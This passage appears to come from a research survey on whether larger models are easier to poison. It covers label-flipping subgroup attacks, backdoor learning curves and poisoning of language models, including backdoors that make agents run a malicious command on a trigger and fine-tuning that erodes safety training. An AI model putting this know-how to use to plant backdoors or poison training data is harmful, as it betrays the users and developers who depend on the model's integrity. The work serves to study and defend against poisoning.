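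One likely problem is that the metrics describe features from a network trained on clean data. When the victim trains the whole network on poisoned data, the feature extractor also changes, so the classes may be less well separated. Suya and colleagues expect the metrics to work better when the victim uses a fixed, pretrained extractor, because the poison then affects only the linear layer.

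## Experiments on model size with subgroup and backdoor attacks

Under indiscriminate attacks, linear models usually lost more accuracy than neural networks. Subgroup and backdoor attacks can reverse that order, because a model with a flexible boundary can misclassify inputs in one region while still classifying the rest correctly.

### Bending the boundary around one subgroup

Suppose an attacker flips 200 of the 300 labels in a cluster of blue points, and other blue clusters surround it. Classifying the whole cluster as red then produces 100 fewer training errors than classifying it as blue. A neural network can enclose the cluster in its own boundary and change no other prediction. A linear model has a straight boundary, so it can't put the cluster on the red side without also putting some neighbouring points there. If it misclassifies 600 neighbouring points this way, it makes 500 more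 errors overall, so training leaves the boundary roughly where it was.

Gupta and colleagues demonstrate this on synthetic data with two features. They scatter 25 subgroup centres around two class centres, draw normally distributed points around each one and flip some labels at random. They then poison one subgroup at a ratio of 2, which makes two of every three labels in it wrong, and train logistic regression and several neural networks. The logistic regression boundary hardly moves, because nearby subgroups with correct labels hold it in place. A two-layer network with 300 nodes bends its boundary to fit the poisoned points.

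The demonstration shows pictures of the boundaries but does not measure the damage, and the outcome depends on where the subgroup lies. A straight boundary can easily tilt across a subgroup at the edge of the data, as Rose and colleagues found with linear SVMs.

### Locally dependent learners

Gupta and colleagues describe this behaviour with a model in which the data are a mixture of k separate subgroups. A learner is δ-local if its prediction for any training example x is distributed almost like its prediction for a random member of the same subgroup. With two classes, the condition is

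|P(f(x) = 1) − P(f(x′) = 1)| ≤ δ

where f is the trained model, x′ is a random member of x's subgroup, and the probabilities also cover the randomness of training. If repeated training runs label a particular comment toxic 90% of the time and a random comment from its subgroup toxic 85% of the time, the difference is 0.05. A learner with δ = 0 treats all members of a subgroup alike.

This definition is too weak to support the argument. A classifier that labels every input toxic has δ = 0, even though changing one subgroup's labels may not affect it. Logistic regression can also come close to δ = 0 when each subgroup is a tight cluster away from the boundary, even though it can't label the clusters independently. Jagielski and colleagues, who introduced subpopulation attacks, had used a stricter definition, in which a subgroup's prediction depends only on the labels inside it, and this independence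 exposes the subgroup to attack.

### How many labels the attacker must flip

Theorem 1 in Gupta and colleagues' paper concerns a learner with δ = 0 that makes as few training errors as possible. If a subgroup has a share γ of the distribution and the training set has n examples, the theorem says that flipping 2γn of the subgroup's labels causes misclassification with a probability of

1 − exp(−9γn/5)

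The proof assumes that the learner gives each subgroup its most common label, so flipping more than half of a subgroup's labels reverses the prediction for the whole subgroup.

The attack size in the theorem is about four times what this argument requires. With 30,000 training examples and a γ of 1%, the subgroup has about 300 members. If all their labels are correct, 151 flips are enough, but the theorem uses 600, twice the number of labels in the subgroup.

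The factor of 2 comes from a safety margin at the end of the proof. The subgroup's size varies by chance, and the proof shows that it exceeds 4γn with a probability of at most exp(−9γn/5). Half of 4γn is 2γn. A much smaller margin would be enough, since the same inequality shows that 180 flips suffice in this example with a probability of more than 99%. An attacker who can count the subgroup's members needs no margin.

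The same expression appears in an earlier theorem by Jagielski and colleagues, where it makes more sense because their attacker adds points instead of flipping labels. This attacker has to add 300 wrong labels to cancel 300 correct ones, while 150 flips would have the same effect because each flip removes a correct label and adds a wrong one. Their theorem covers the smallest subgroup, which has fewer than 2γn members with high probability. With 1,000 training examples and a smallest subgroup of 1%, an attack of 20 points is enough.

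Defences that discard examples the model fits poorly can worsen the effect of poisoning once wrong labels outnumber correct ones. Jagielski and colleagues illustrate this with logistic regression on three subgroups of 20 points each, one of which they poison with 30 extra points. TRIM, a defence that repeatedly removes the examples with the highest loss, removes the genuine points in that subgroup as if they were the poisoned ones.

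Neither theorem includes the number of parameters. Gupta and colleagues connect them to model size by arguing that larger networks memorise more rare examples and so become more local, but they don't measure δ for any real model. They also cite work that found local dependence in linear models with more parameters than training examples, so a linear model with many input features could have the same weakness.

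### Poisoning 1,626 models

Gupta and colleagues then ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on three datasets, flipping labels in one subgroup at a time. The last two columns give the increase in average target damage from the smallest model to the largest.

| Dataset and task | Models | Subgroups defined by | Extra damage, ratio 1 | Extra damage, ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: is income above $50,000? | Logistic regression and fully connected networks | Ethnicity, gender, education | 82% | 89% |
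| CivilComments: is an internet comment toxic? | BERT Tiny, BERT Small, BERT Medium, DistilBERT | Toxicity and the group mentioned, such as a religion | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA: is the person in a photo male or female? | ResNet18, ResNet50, ResNet101 | Age, hair colour, skin tone, beard, build | 0% | 22% |

BERT is a family of pretrained language networks. The three ResNets have 11, 26 and 45 million parameters. The percentages appear to be relative differences, so if the smallest model on Adult lost 20 points of accuracy on a subgroup, the largest would lose about 38.

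The larger models often ended up less accurate as well. At a ratio of 2, DistilBERT was less accurate than BERT Tiny on 21 of the 32 CivilComments subgroups, and the largest CelebA model was less accurate than the smallest on six of eight. After the indiscriminate attacks on MNIST, by contrast, the networks still made fewer errors than logistic regression. On the subgroups where the larger model ended up less accurate, its greater target damage can't be due only to higher accuracy before the attack.

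Only the Adult experiments include a linear model. The other two sets of experiments compare smaller and larger non-linear networks, and the BERT models differ in pretraining as well as size.

The amount of poison also affects how to interpret these results. At a ratio of 2, a model that learns the false label is fitting most of its training data for that subgroup. A rigid model resists the poison because it gives more weight to the neighbouring subgroups. The same rigidity would cause errors if the subgroup's true labels differed from its neighbours'.

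### Subgroup size

Most of the difference between models came from medium-sized subgroups. The table shows results at a ratio of 2 for three subgroups from CivilComments, which has 269,037 training comments.

| Subgroup | Members | Labels flipped | Share of all training labels | Target damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, mentions Buddhists | 314 | 209 | 0.08% | 2% for BERT Tiny, 82% for BERT Medium |
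| Toxic, mentions Black people | 3,111 | 2,074 | 0.8% | Models differ by at most 22 points |
| Non-toxic, mentions other religions | 5,541 | 3,694 | 1.4% | 79% on average |

The smallest subgroups were hard to poison at every model size, with average target damage of 4 points on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA, even with a lot of poison. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models don't extend the false label from the poisoned examples to the rest of such a subgroup. A network could memorise 25 wrong labels one by one and still classify new members correctly. Even the largest models were therefore not fully local, since a fully local learner would be vulnerable at any subgroup size. Low initial accuracy could also limit the damage, because it leaves less accuracy to lose.

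Large subgroups were vulnerable at every model size. At a ratio of 2, target damage differed between models by only 2 points on CivilComments and 1 on CelebA. Attacks on these subgroups change a substantial share of the whole dataset, so they affect even low-capacity models. For example, the largest subgroup in CelebA has 60,026 members, and flipping two-thirds of their labels changes about a quarter of all training labels.

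Gupta and colleagues found that larger subgroups generally suffered more damage, while Rose and colleagues found no clear link between subgroup size and vulnerability in linear SVMs. These results needn't conflict, because Gupta and colleagues add false labels in proportion to the subgroup's size, whereas Rose and colleagues measure the smallest attack that succeeds.

Gupta and colleagues conjecture that target damage also depends on how easily a model can recognise the subgroup. For subgroups that made up 3% of the training set, target damage in the largest model reached 80% on Adult but only about 35% on CivilComments and 25% on CelebA. Adult lists the subgroup's defining characteristics as inputs, whereas a model trained on CelebA has to infer hair colour or age from a photograph.

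### Earlier comparisons of small and large models

Jagielski and colleagues had already seen more damage in larger models. Their attacker can define the target subgroup by recorded characteristics or use an algorithm to find clusters in the features of a trained network. Clusters usually worked better. For a model that classifies faces by gender, at a ratio of 2, target damage averaged over the five worst-hit subgroups was 19.2% with recorded characteristics and 33.5% with clusters.

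The table gives the average target damage to the five worst-hit clusters. VGG-16 is an image network pretrained on ImageNet, and UTKFace is the face dataset.

| Data | Part of the model trained | Clean accuracy | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | Last layer of VGG-16 | 84.6% | 9.4% | 13.2% | 33.5% |
| UTKFace | All of VGG-16 | 96.3% | 24.4% | 38.5% | 43.2% |
| IMDB | Last block of BERT and classifier | 88.9% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 6.1% |
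| IMDB | All of BERT | 91.3% | 3.5% | 12.9% | 30.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 80.3% | 16.3% | 32.7% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | All of VGG-16 | 86.3% | 29.4% | 61.6% | 62.7% |

The UTKFace rows come close to comparing linear and non-linear learning. Training only the last layer of VGG-16 fits a linear classifier with about 8,000 weights on fixed features, while training the whole network adjusts 134 million weights. At a ratio of 1, target damage was almost three times as large for the fully trained network.

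These are the worst-hit subgroups for each model, so the rows don't necessarily compare the same people or pictures. The damage depends heavily on how the subgroups are chosen. When Jagielski and colleagues attacked VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 using clusters from a different network, target damage at a ratio of 1 fell from 61.6% to 15.7%. The larger models also weren't always better at preserving accuracy on other data. On UTKFace, average collateral damage was 2.9% for the fully trained network and 0.3% for the linear layer.

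A stronger attack reversed the order of the two UTKFace models. Jagielski and colleagues chose ten subgroups and optimised the poisoned images instead of only changing their labels. Gradient optimisation estimates an image's effect from a single training step. Influence functions give a more accurate estimate that accounts for the curvature of the loss. The ratio in the table is 1.

| Attack | Last layer only | Whole network |
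|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 8.4% | 23.5% |
| Gradient optimisation | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| Influence functions | 38.6% | Too slow to run |

The linear layer lost more accuracy than the whole network under the most damaging attack tested on each, including at ratios of 0.5 and 2. The influence attack took 5.4 hours on average against the linear layer and would have taken more than a day against the whole network. As with indiscriminate attacks, the linear model is easier to optimise against. The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable to subgroup attacks therefore comes mainly from attacks that use wrong labels and leave the inputs unchanged.

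### How quickly a model learns a trigger

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured how readily different models learn a backdoor by gradually increasing the weight of the poisoned examples. For each weight β between 0 and 1, they train the model whose parameters w minimise

L(clean; w) + β·L(poison; w) + λΩ(w)

where L is the loss and λΩ(w) is the regularization penalty. At β = 0 the model ignores the poison, and at β = 1 it gives poisoned and clean examples equal weight. The backdoor learning curve plots the model's loss on test images with the trigger, labelled as the attacker wants, against β. A curve that falls steeply from the start indicates a model that learns the backdoor quickly.

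The slope at β = 0 is

−∇L(triggered test images) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(poison)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, including the penalty. Cinà and colleagues rescale this slope to lie between −1 and 1, with higher values for faster learning.

The formula shows why regularization can slow the learning of a backdoor. A penalty of λ‖w‖² adds 2λ to the curvature in every direction. Suppose the trigger uses a corner pixel that clean images almost never use, so the clean data contribute a curvature of only 0.01. The total curvature is then 0.03 with λ = 0.01 and 20.01 with λ = 10. If the gradients are the same, the initial response to the trigger is about 670 times weaker with the stronger penalty. The penalty has less effect on weights that the clean data already determine, because their curvature is already higher. Regularization can therefore restrict the unused inputs that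 provide room for a backdoor under Manoj and Blum's measure of memorization capacity.

### Regularization in linear and kernel models

Cinà and colleagues tested linear SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and SVMs with an RBF kernel on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each task had 1,500 training images, and they usually altered 10% of them. For CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, the classifiers took features from a pretrained network as input.

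Less regularized models learned the backdoor faster, and so did RBF models with a larger γ, which allows a more curved boundary. In flexible models, the loss on clean images stayed almost constant as they learned the backdoor. Linear models had to increase their weights to learn the trigger, and on MNIST the largest new weights appeared in the corner where the trigger was. An RBF model with a large γ and weak regularization could learn the trigger without growing more complex.

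Some settings gave high accuracy on clean images and a weak backdoor. For the RBF models, these settings combined strong regularization with a small γ. For linear models, the paper places these settings among the weakly regularized classifiers. This may be a mistake, because it conflicts with the paper's learning curves and its advice to regularize as much as possible. Larger or more visible triggers left fewer safe settings. Defenders may also have to give up a little accuracy on clean images.

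Koh and colleagues' warning about strong regularization doesn't conflict with this advice, since it concerns indiscriminate attacks.

Cinà and colleagues also made the task easier for the linear models by giving each original class its own trigger. The attacker wanted sevens with a trigger to be classified as ones, and ones with a trigger as sevens. They used separate triggers because a trigger on a black corner adds the same amount to every image's score in a linear model, so a single trigger can't raise some scores and lower others. A non-linear model could learn to reverse both classes with one trigger, so some backdoors work only against non-linear models.

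### Two sizes of ResNet

Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained ResNet18 and ResNet50 networks on all ten Imagenette classes. The table shows the share of test images containing the trigger that each network assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

| Poisoned share of training data | Epochs | ResNet18 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 72.0% |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 80.7% |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 94.4% |
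| 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 95.1% |

The backdoor worked better in ResNet50 than in the smaller ResNet18 every time, and longer training strengthened it in both. With 10 epochs, the gap between the networks narrowed from about 30 points at 5% poison to 6 points at 15%, because the backdoor already worked on most images in ResNet18. ResNet50 was also more accurate on clean images (97.8% to 98.9%, against 95.7% to 97.4%), so ordinary test results gave little sign of the attack. Two networks are too few to establish a trend with size, especially since they differ in depth and in their pretrained features.

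The learning slope is less informative about networks. At the smallest change in β, it was above 0.995 for both ResNets in all four settings, although the backdoor's success rate ranged from 41.6% to 95.1%.

### Later work on backdoors and capacity

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for non-linear models to be easier to backdoor. It compares a linear model with a quadratic neuron, a small non-linear model that learns its own features. For a fixed success rate, the trigger strength that each model requires grows as the poisoned share π shrinks:

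- in proportion to π^(−1/2) for the linear model;
- in proportion to π^(−1/4) for the quadratic neuron.

With one-hundredth as much poison, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model but only about 3.2 times as strong against the neuron. Experiments on synthetic and real data followed the two laws. Learning features lets the attacker use less poison or a weaker trigger, but the highest achievable success rate is the same for both models. A single neuron has about as many weights as a linear classifier, which suggests that the attacker's advantage doesn't depend on a large parameter count.

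Training with a stronger trigger can also make a backdoor attack less effective. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) proves for a linear classifier that as the trigger in the training data becomes very strong, the trained weights approach those of a model without a backdoor. For example, a weight of only 0.1 is enough for a trigger of strength 100 to add 10 points to the score, but if the attacker later uses a trigger of strength 5, that weight adds only half a point. In Cinà and colleagues' experiments, larger triggers sped up learning, but the test images had triggers of the same size as the training images.

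Evidence from larger modern networks is mixed. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), triggers designed on a ResNet18, a convolutional network, succeeded most often against vision transformers. The paper attributes this to the transformers' greater capacity, but they also process images differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. By contrast, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that a fixed number of poisoned documents worked about equally well on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

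## Experiments on language models of different sizes

Studies of poisoned language models compare small neural networks with larger ones and include no linear baseline. They can therefore show whether more parameters make a network easier to poison, but not whether a network is easier to poison than a linear classifier. Nearly all of them measure how often a model shows one behaviour the attacker planted, whereas Halder and colleagues studied the general loss of quality on clean text.

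### Fine-tuning on the same poisoned data

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks described in words, which teaches the model to follow instructions. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) attacked instruction tuning in T5 language models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters.

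In Wan and colleagues' main experiment, the attacker wanted the model to classify any text containing a chosen name as positive. The training data came from ten datasets with about 500 examples each, and 100 poisoned examples made up roughly 2% of the total. They tested the models on negative texts containing the name, taken from 13 tasks not used in training. The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many of these texts as the smallest model. Its misclassification rate was close to 100%, so the largest model's rate could hardly be higher. Larger models also needed fewer training steps to reach the same misclassification rate.

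The models' order of vulnerability changed in another experiment, where the attacker aimed to make the model fail at any task whenever the name appeared. Average scores fell by 36.9 points in the smallest model and 25.0 in the largest. Some of that loss came from inserting the name itself, which can change a text's correct answer. An unpoisoned model lost about 8 points for this reason.

Wan and colleagues also tried to protect the 3-billion-parameter model by reducing what they call its effective capacity. Stopping training after two epochs instead of ten cut the misclassification rate from 92.8% to 21.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5 points. The poisoned examples were unusual, and the model learned them later than the rest.

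This work has one indirect link to linear models. Wan and colleagues chose their poisoned examples by working out what would most affect a linear classifier that counts words, and the examples still worked on a network with 11 billion parameters. But they did not poison such a classifier for comparison.

### A larger set of models

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that three sizes of one model are too few to establish a trend. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned.

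They scored each model's harmful behaviour from 0 to 1 and recorded how much the score rose during fine-tuning. They then regressed that rise on the logarithm of the parameter count, controlling for model family and poisoning rate. The table gives the results after five epochs. The last column is calculated from the coefficients and assumes natural logarithms.

| What the poisoned examples teach | Coefficient | p-value | Extra rise in score for a model ten times larger |
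|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Hostility towards one politician | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Writing insecure code if the prompt gives a certain year | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.06 |

Larger models learned all three behaviours more readily on average. However, only the insecure code is a backdoor in the sense of having a trigger, and the trend for that behaviour could be due to chance. Bowen and colleagues tested OpenAI's models separately, and the results were no clearer. Most of these models did not learn the code backdoor, but GPT-4o mini, presumably smaller than GPT-4o, partly learned it at 2% poison.

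The trend for harmful requests is statistically stronger but harder to interpret. The scoring system gives more points to specific and convincing answers, so a large model may score higher than a small one because it writes better answers, even if it refuses at least as often. Subtracting the score before fine-tuning doesn't solve this, because a model that refuses everything starts near zero regardless of its ability. Bowen and colleagues suggest two other explanations: larger models may learn from fewer examples, or fine-tuning may remove their safety training more easily.

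In Google's Gemma 2 family, unlike the others, larger models appeared less susceptible to poisoning. Bowen and colleagues estimate the probability of this reversed trend at 96% for the harmful-request data, above 99.9% for the political data, and only 64% for the code backdoor. They suggest that the cause may be distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The smallest Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion parameters, was also more vulnerable than other models of similar size, so the trend may reflect that model's unusual vulnerability rather than any unusual resistance in the larger ones.

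Without Gemma 2, the trend after five epochs is statistically significant for all three behaviours. This is weaker support than it seems, because Gemma 2 is the only family that doesn't follow the trend, and excluding an exception after seeing the results makes any trend look more consistent.

A smaller comparison in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) is consistent with the general trend. The paper studies adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. A Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples to learn a backdoor than one with 1.5 billion. The larger model had three runs at each count from 3 to 15 poisoned examples, but only one at each count from 20 to 50.

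### 250 documents at every size

In these fine-tuning experiments, small and large models train on the same data, but in pre-training, developers usually give larger models more text. A common rule for using computing power efficiently is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Under this rule, a model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion.

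*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, followed this rule for models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The researchers also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

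The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by comparing the perplexity of the text each model wrote with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase at the end of training exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents.

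The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training across model sizes. The researchers had scattered the poisoned documents at random, so halfway through training, every model had been trained on about half of its poisoned documents. With 500 poisoned documents in particular, the results for different sizes overlapped throughout training.

These results rule out the idea that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, but they don't show that the required number of poisoned documents is the same at every model size. For each model, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 worked, so the minimum lies between those numbers and could differ by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest and largest models.

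### The same number or the same share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of each training set that is, and how many documents an attacker would need to reach the same share as in the smallest model's training set.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a share of 0.0035% |
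|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant the backdoor, so larger models are no more vulnerable by number of documents. They are more vulnerable by share of training data, because the largest model learns the backdoor from about 1/22 of the share that the smallest model needs. Earlier studies of pre-training often assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the data, which for documents of this length would be about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. This assumption made large models look much safer than they are.

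In practice, the comparison depends on how poison reaches the training set. Suppose an attacker has placed 250 poisoned documents in a pool of 260 billion tokens. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on the whole pool would be exposed to all 250. A 600-million-parameter model trained on a random 12 billion of those tokens would be exposed to about 12, far fewer than the 100 that failed. The same attack would succeed only against the larger model, even though a similar number of poisoned documents is enough to compromise either one.

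Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because the larger models were also trained on more clean data. Souly and colleagues favour the interpretation that larger models learn from fewer examples but the extra clean text weakens the poison, so the two effects cancel. This would fit with Bowen and colleagues' results. But in Souly and colleagues' runs with half and double the usual text, this fourfold difference in clean data had little effect on the attack for the two smallest models. This suggests that clean text barely weakens this backdoor. If so, the size effect it cancels must also be small.

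Souly and colleagues checked the role of clean data with another backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many of them into one training step made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

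### Counts and shares in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning experiments also support measuring poisoning by the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

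*SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern for backdoors that make an AI agent use a tool without the user's knowledge. No backdoor reached the paper's 90% success threshold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when poison made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near that boundary, training on identical data could produce different outcomes depending on the random seed. Clean examples did, however, teach the model to behave normally without the trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary prompts.

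*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) varied both model size and dataset size. Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters each needed about 50 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 10,000. The poisoned share needed therefore fell from 5% to 0.5% as the dataset grew. In the adapter experiments, by contrast, the larger model needed fewer poisoned examples, but each comparison covers only two model sizes.

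The required number varies widely across attacks. It was about 50 in *The 'Sure' Trap*, between 100 and 250 for gibberish output, and at least 750 in *SilentCall*. A result such as 250 documents therefore applies only to the behaviour and training procedure tested.

### Biased comments in pre-training data

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who posts biased comments on public web pages to make a model favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The attack has no trigger, so it resembles a subpopulation attack on one topic more than a backdoor. They estimate that an attempt on a randomly chosen page would get poison into a training set about 0.13% of the time, partly because only 3.4% of the pages they examined had comments.

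They pretrained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using about 40 tokens per parameter. Poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then instruction-tuned each model on clean data and checked how often it gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points poisoning added to that rate, compared with a clean model of the same size.

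| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison | Effect retained at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 14% |

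Before instruction tuning, poisoning 0.1% of the training data had roughly the same effect at every model size, but poisoning 0.001% had almost four times as large an effect on the biggest model as on the smallest. This does not necessarily mean that bigger models are more sensitive, because the same percentage of a larger training set contains more poison. At 0.001%, the smallest model was trained on about 26,000 poisoned tokens and the largest on about 520,000.

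Comparing models with similar amounts of poison removes most of the difference. Graf and colleagues do not make this comparison, but their results allow it:

| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Effect (points) | Larger model | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 million | 65 million parameters, 0.01% | 9.5 | 709 million parameters, 0.001% | 11.1 |
| About 0.6 million | 150 million parameters, 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3 billion parameters, 0.001% | 11.2 |
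| About 3 million | 65 million parameters, 0.1% | 18.6 | 709 million parameters, 0.01% | 17.6 |

The larger model shows a slightly stronger effect in one pair and a weaker one in the other two, so neither size shows a consistently stronger effect. The amount of poison predicts the effect better than its share of the data does, as it did for the gibberish backdoor. The effect also seems to level off at about 20 points, which would explain why the results at 0.1% hardly vary.

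After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept 40% of the effect at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, while the two largest kept less than 15%. They kept slightly more at lower rates; the 1.3-billion-parameter model, for example, kept 18% at 0.01% and 21% at 0.001%. Larger models may learn more from the clean instruction data as well as from the poison, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

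The effect also shrank with model size when Graf and colleagues wrote the poison in two less conspicuous formats. In the plainest format, which didn't label the question and answer, the effect at 0.1% fell from 9.0 points in the smallest model to slightly below zero in the largest. But the tests used only 20 held-out questions for each of three pairs of companies, so differences of a point or two between the larger models may be noise.

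### Backdoors that survive later training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) tested whether backdoors survive instruction and safety training, which Souly and colleagues did not test. It used models meant to act as agents that type commands into a computer. The attacker wanted the finished agent to run a particular malicious command when a trigger appeared. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request.

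They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, so the number and share of poisoned documents were the same for every size. All later training used clean data. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the agent produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts, averaged over three seeds.

| Parameters | Ordinary text as trigger | Range across seeds | Rare string as trigger |
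|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 10.5% |

Success rose with model size for both triggers. Counting single attempts instead of 32 gives lower rates but the same order: 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9% with ordinary text. The ranges for the two smaller models are wide, so the size of the gaps is uncertain. Because the data was held fixed, the smallest model had about 167 training tokens per parameter and the largest only 25, so the models differed in how thoroughly they were trained as well as in size.

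These results conflict with those of Graf and colleagues, whose larger models lost more of the planted bias. Instruction tuning weakened the bias in Graf and colleagues' models, which had been clear after pre-training, but it made the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest model far more effective, raising success with ordinary text from 30.2% to 92.0%. Before instruction tuning, that model had not learned the conversational format in which it would receive requests. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through later training. This could be true of a command tied to a trigger but not of a general preference between companies.

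Hu and colleagues also ran experiments in which the training data grew with the model, from 15 to 40 to 100 billion tokens. Although 250 poisoned documents had been enough to cause gibberish, they did not make an agent of any size produce the malicious command. The table shows the results for 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string.

| Parameters | Poisoned share of tokens | Success after all training |
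|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Success rose sharply from the first row to the second even though the poisoned share fell, which suggests that the larger model was easier to poison. The third row doesn't continue that trend. Each figure comes from a single run, and runs varied considerably in the main experiment, so we can't tell from these results whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents, or whether it rises with model size when the data also grow.

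Hu and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI developer Anthropic, expect the most advanced models to be at least as vulnerable as their 4-billion-parameter one, because vulnerability rose steadily with model size in the experiments with fixed data. They acknowledge that testing this would take far more computing power. However, developers train larger models on more text, and Hu and colleagues have not yet found a steady rise when the amount of data grows with the model.
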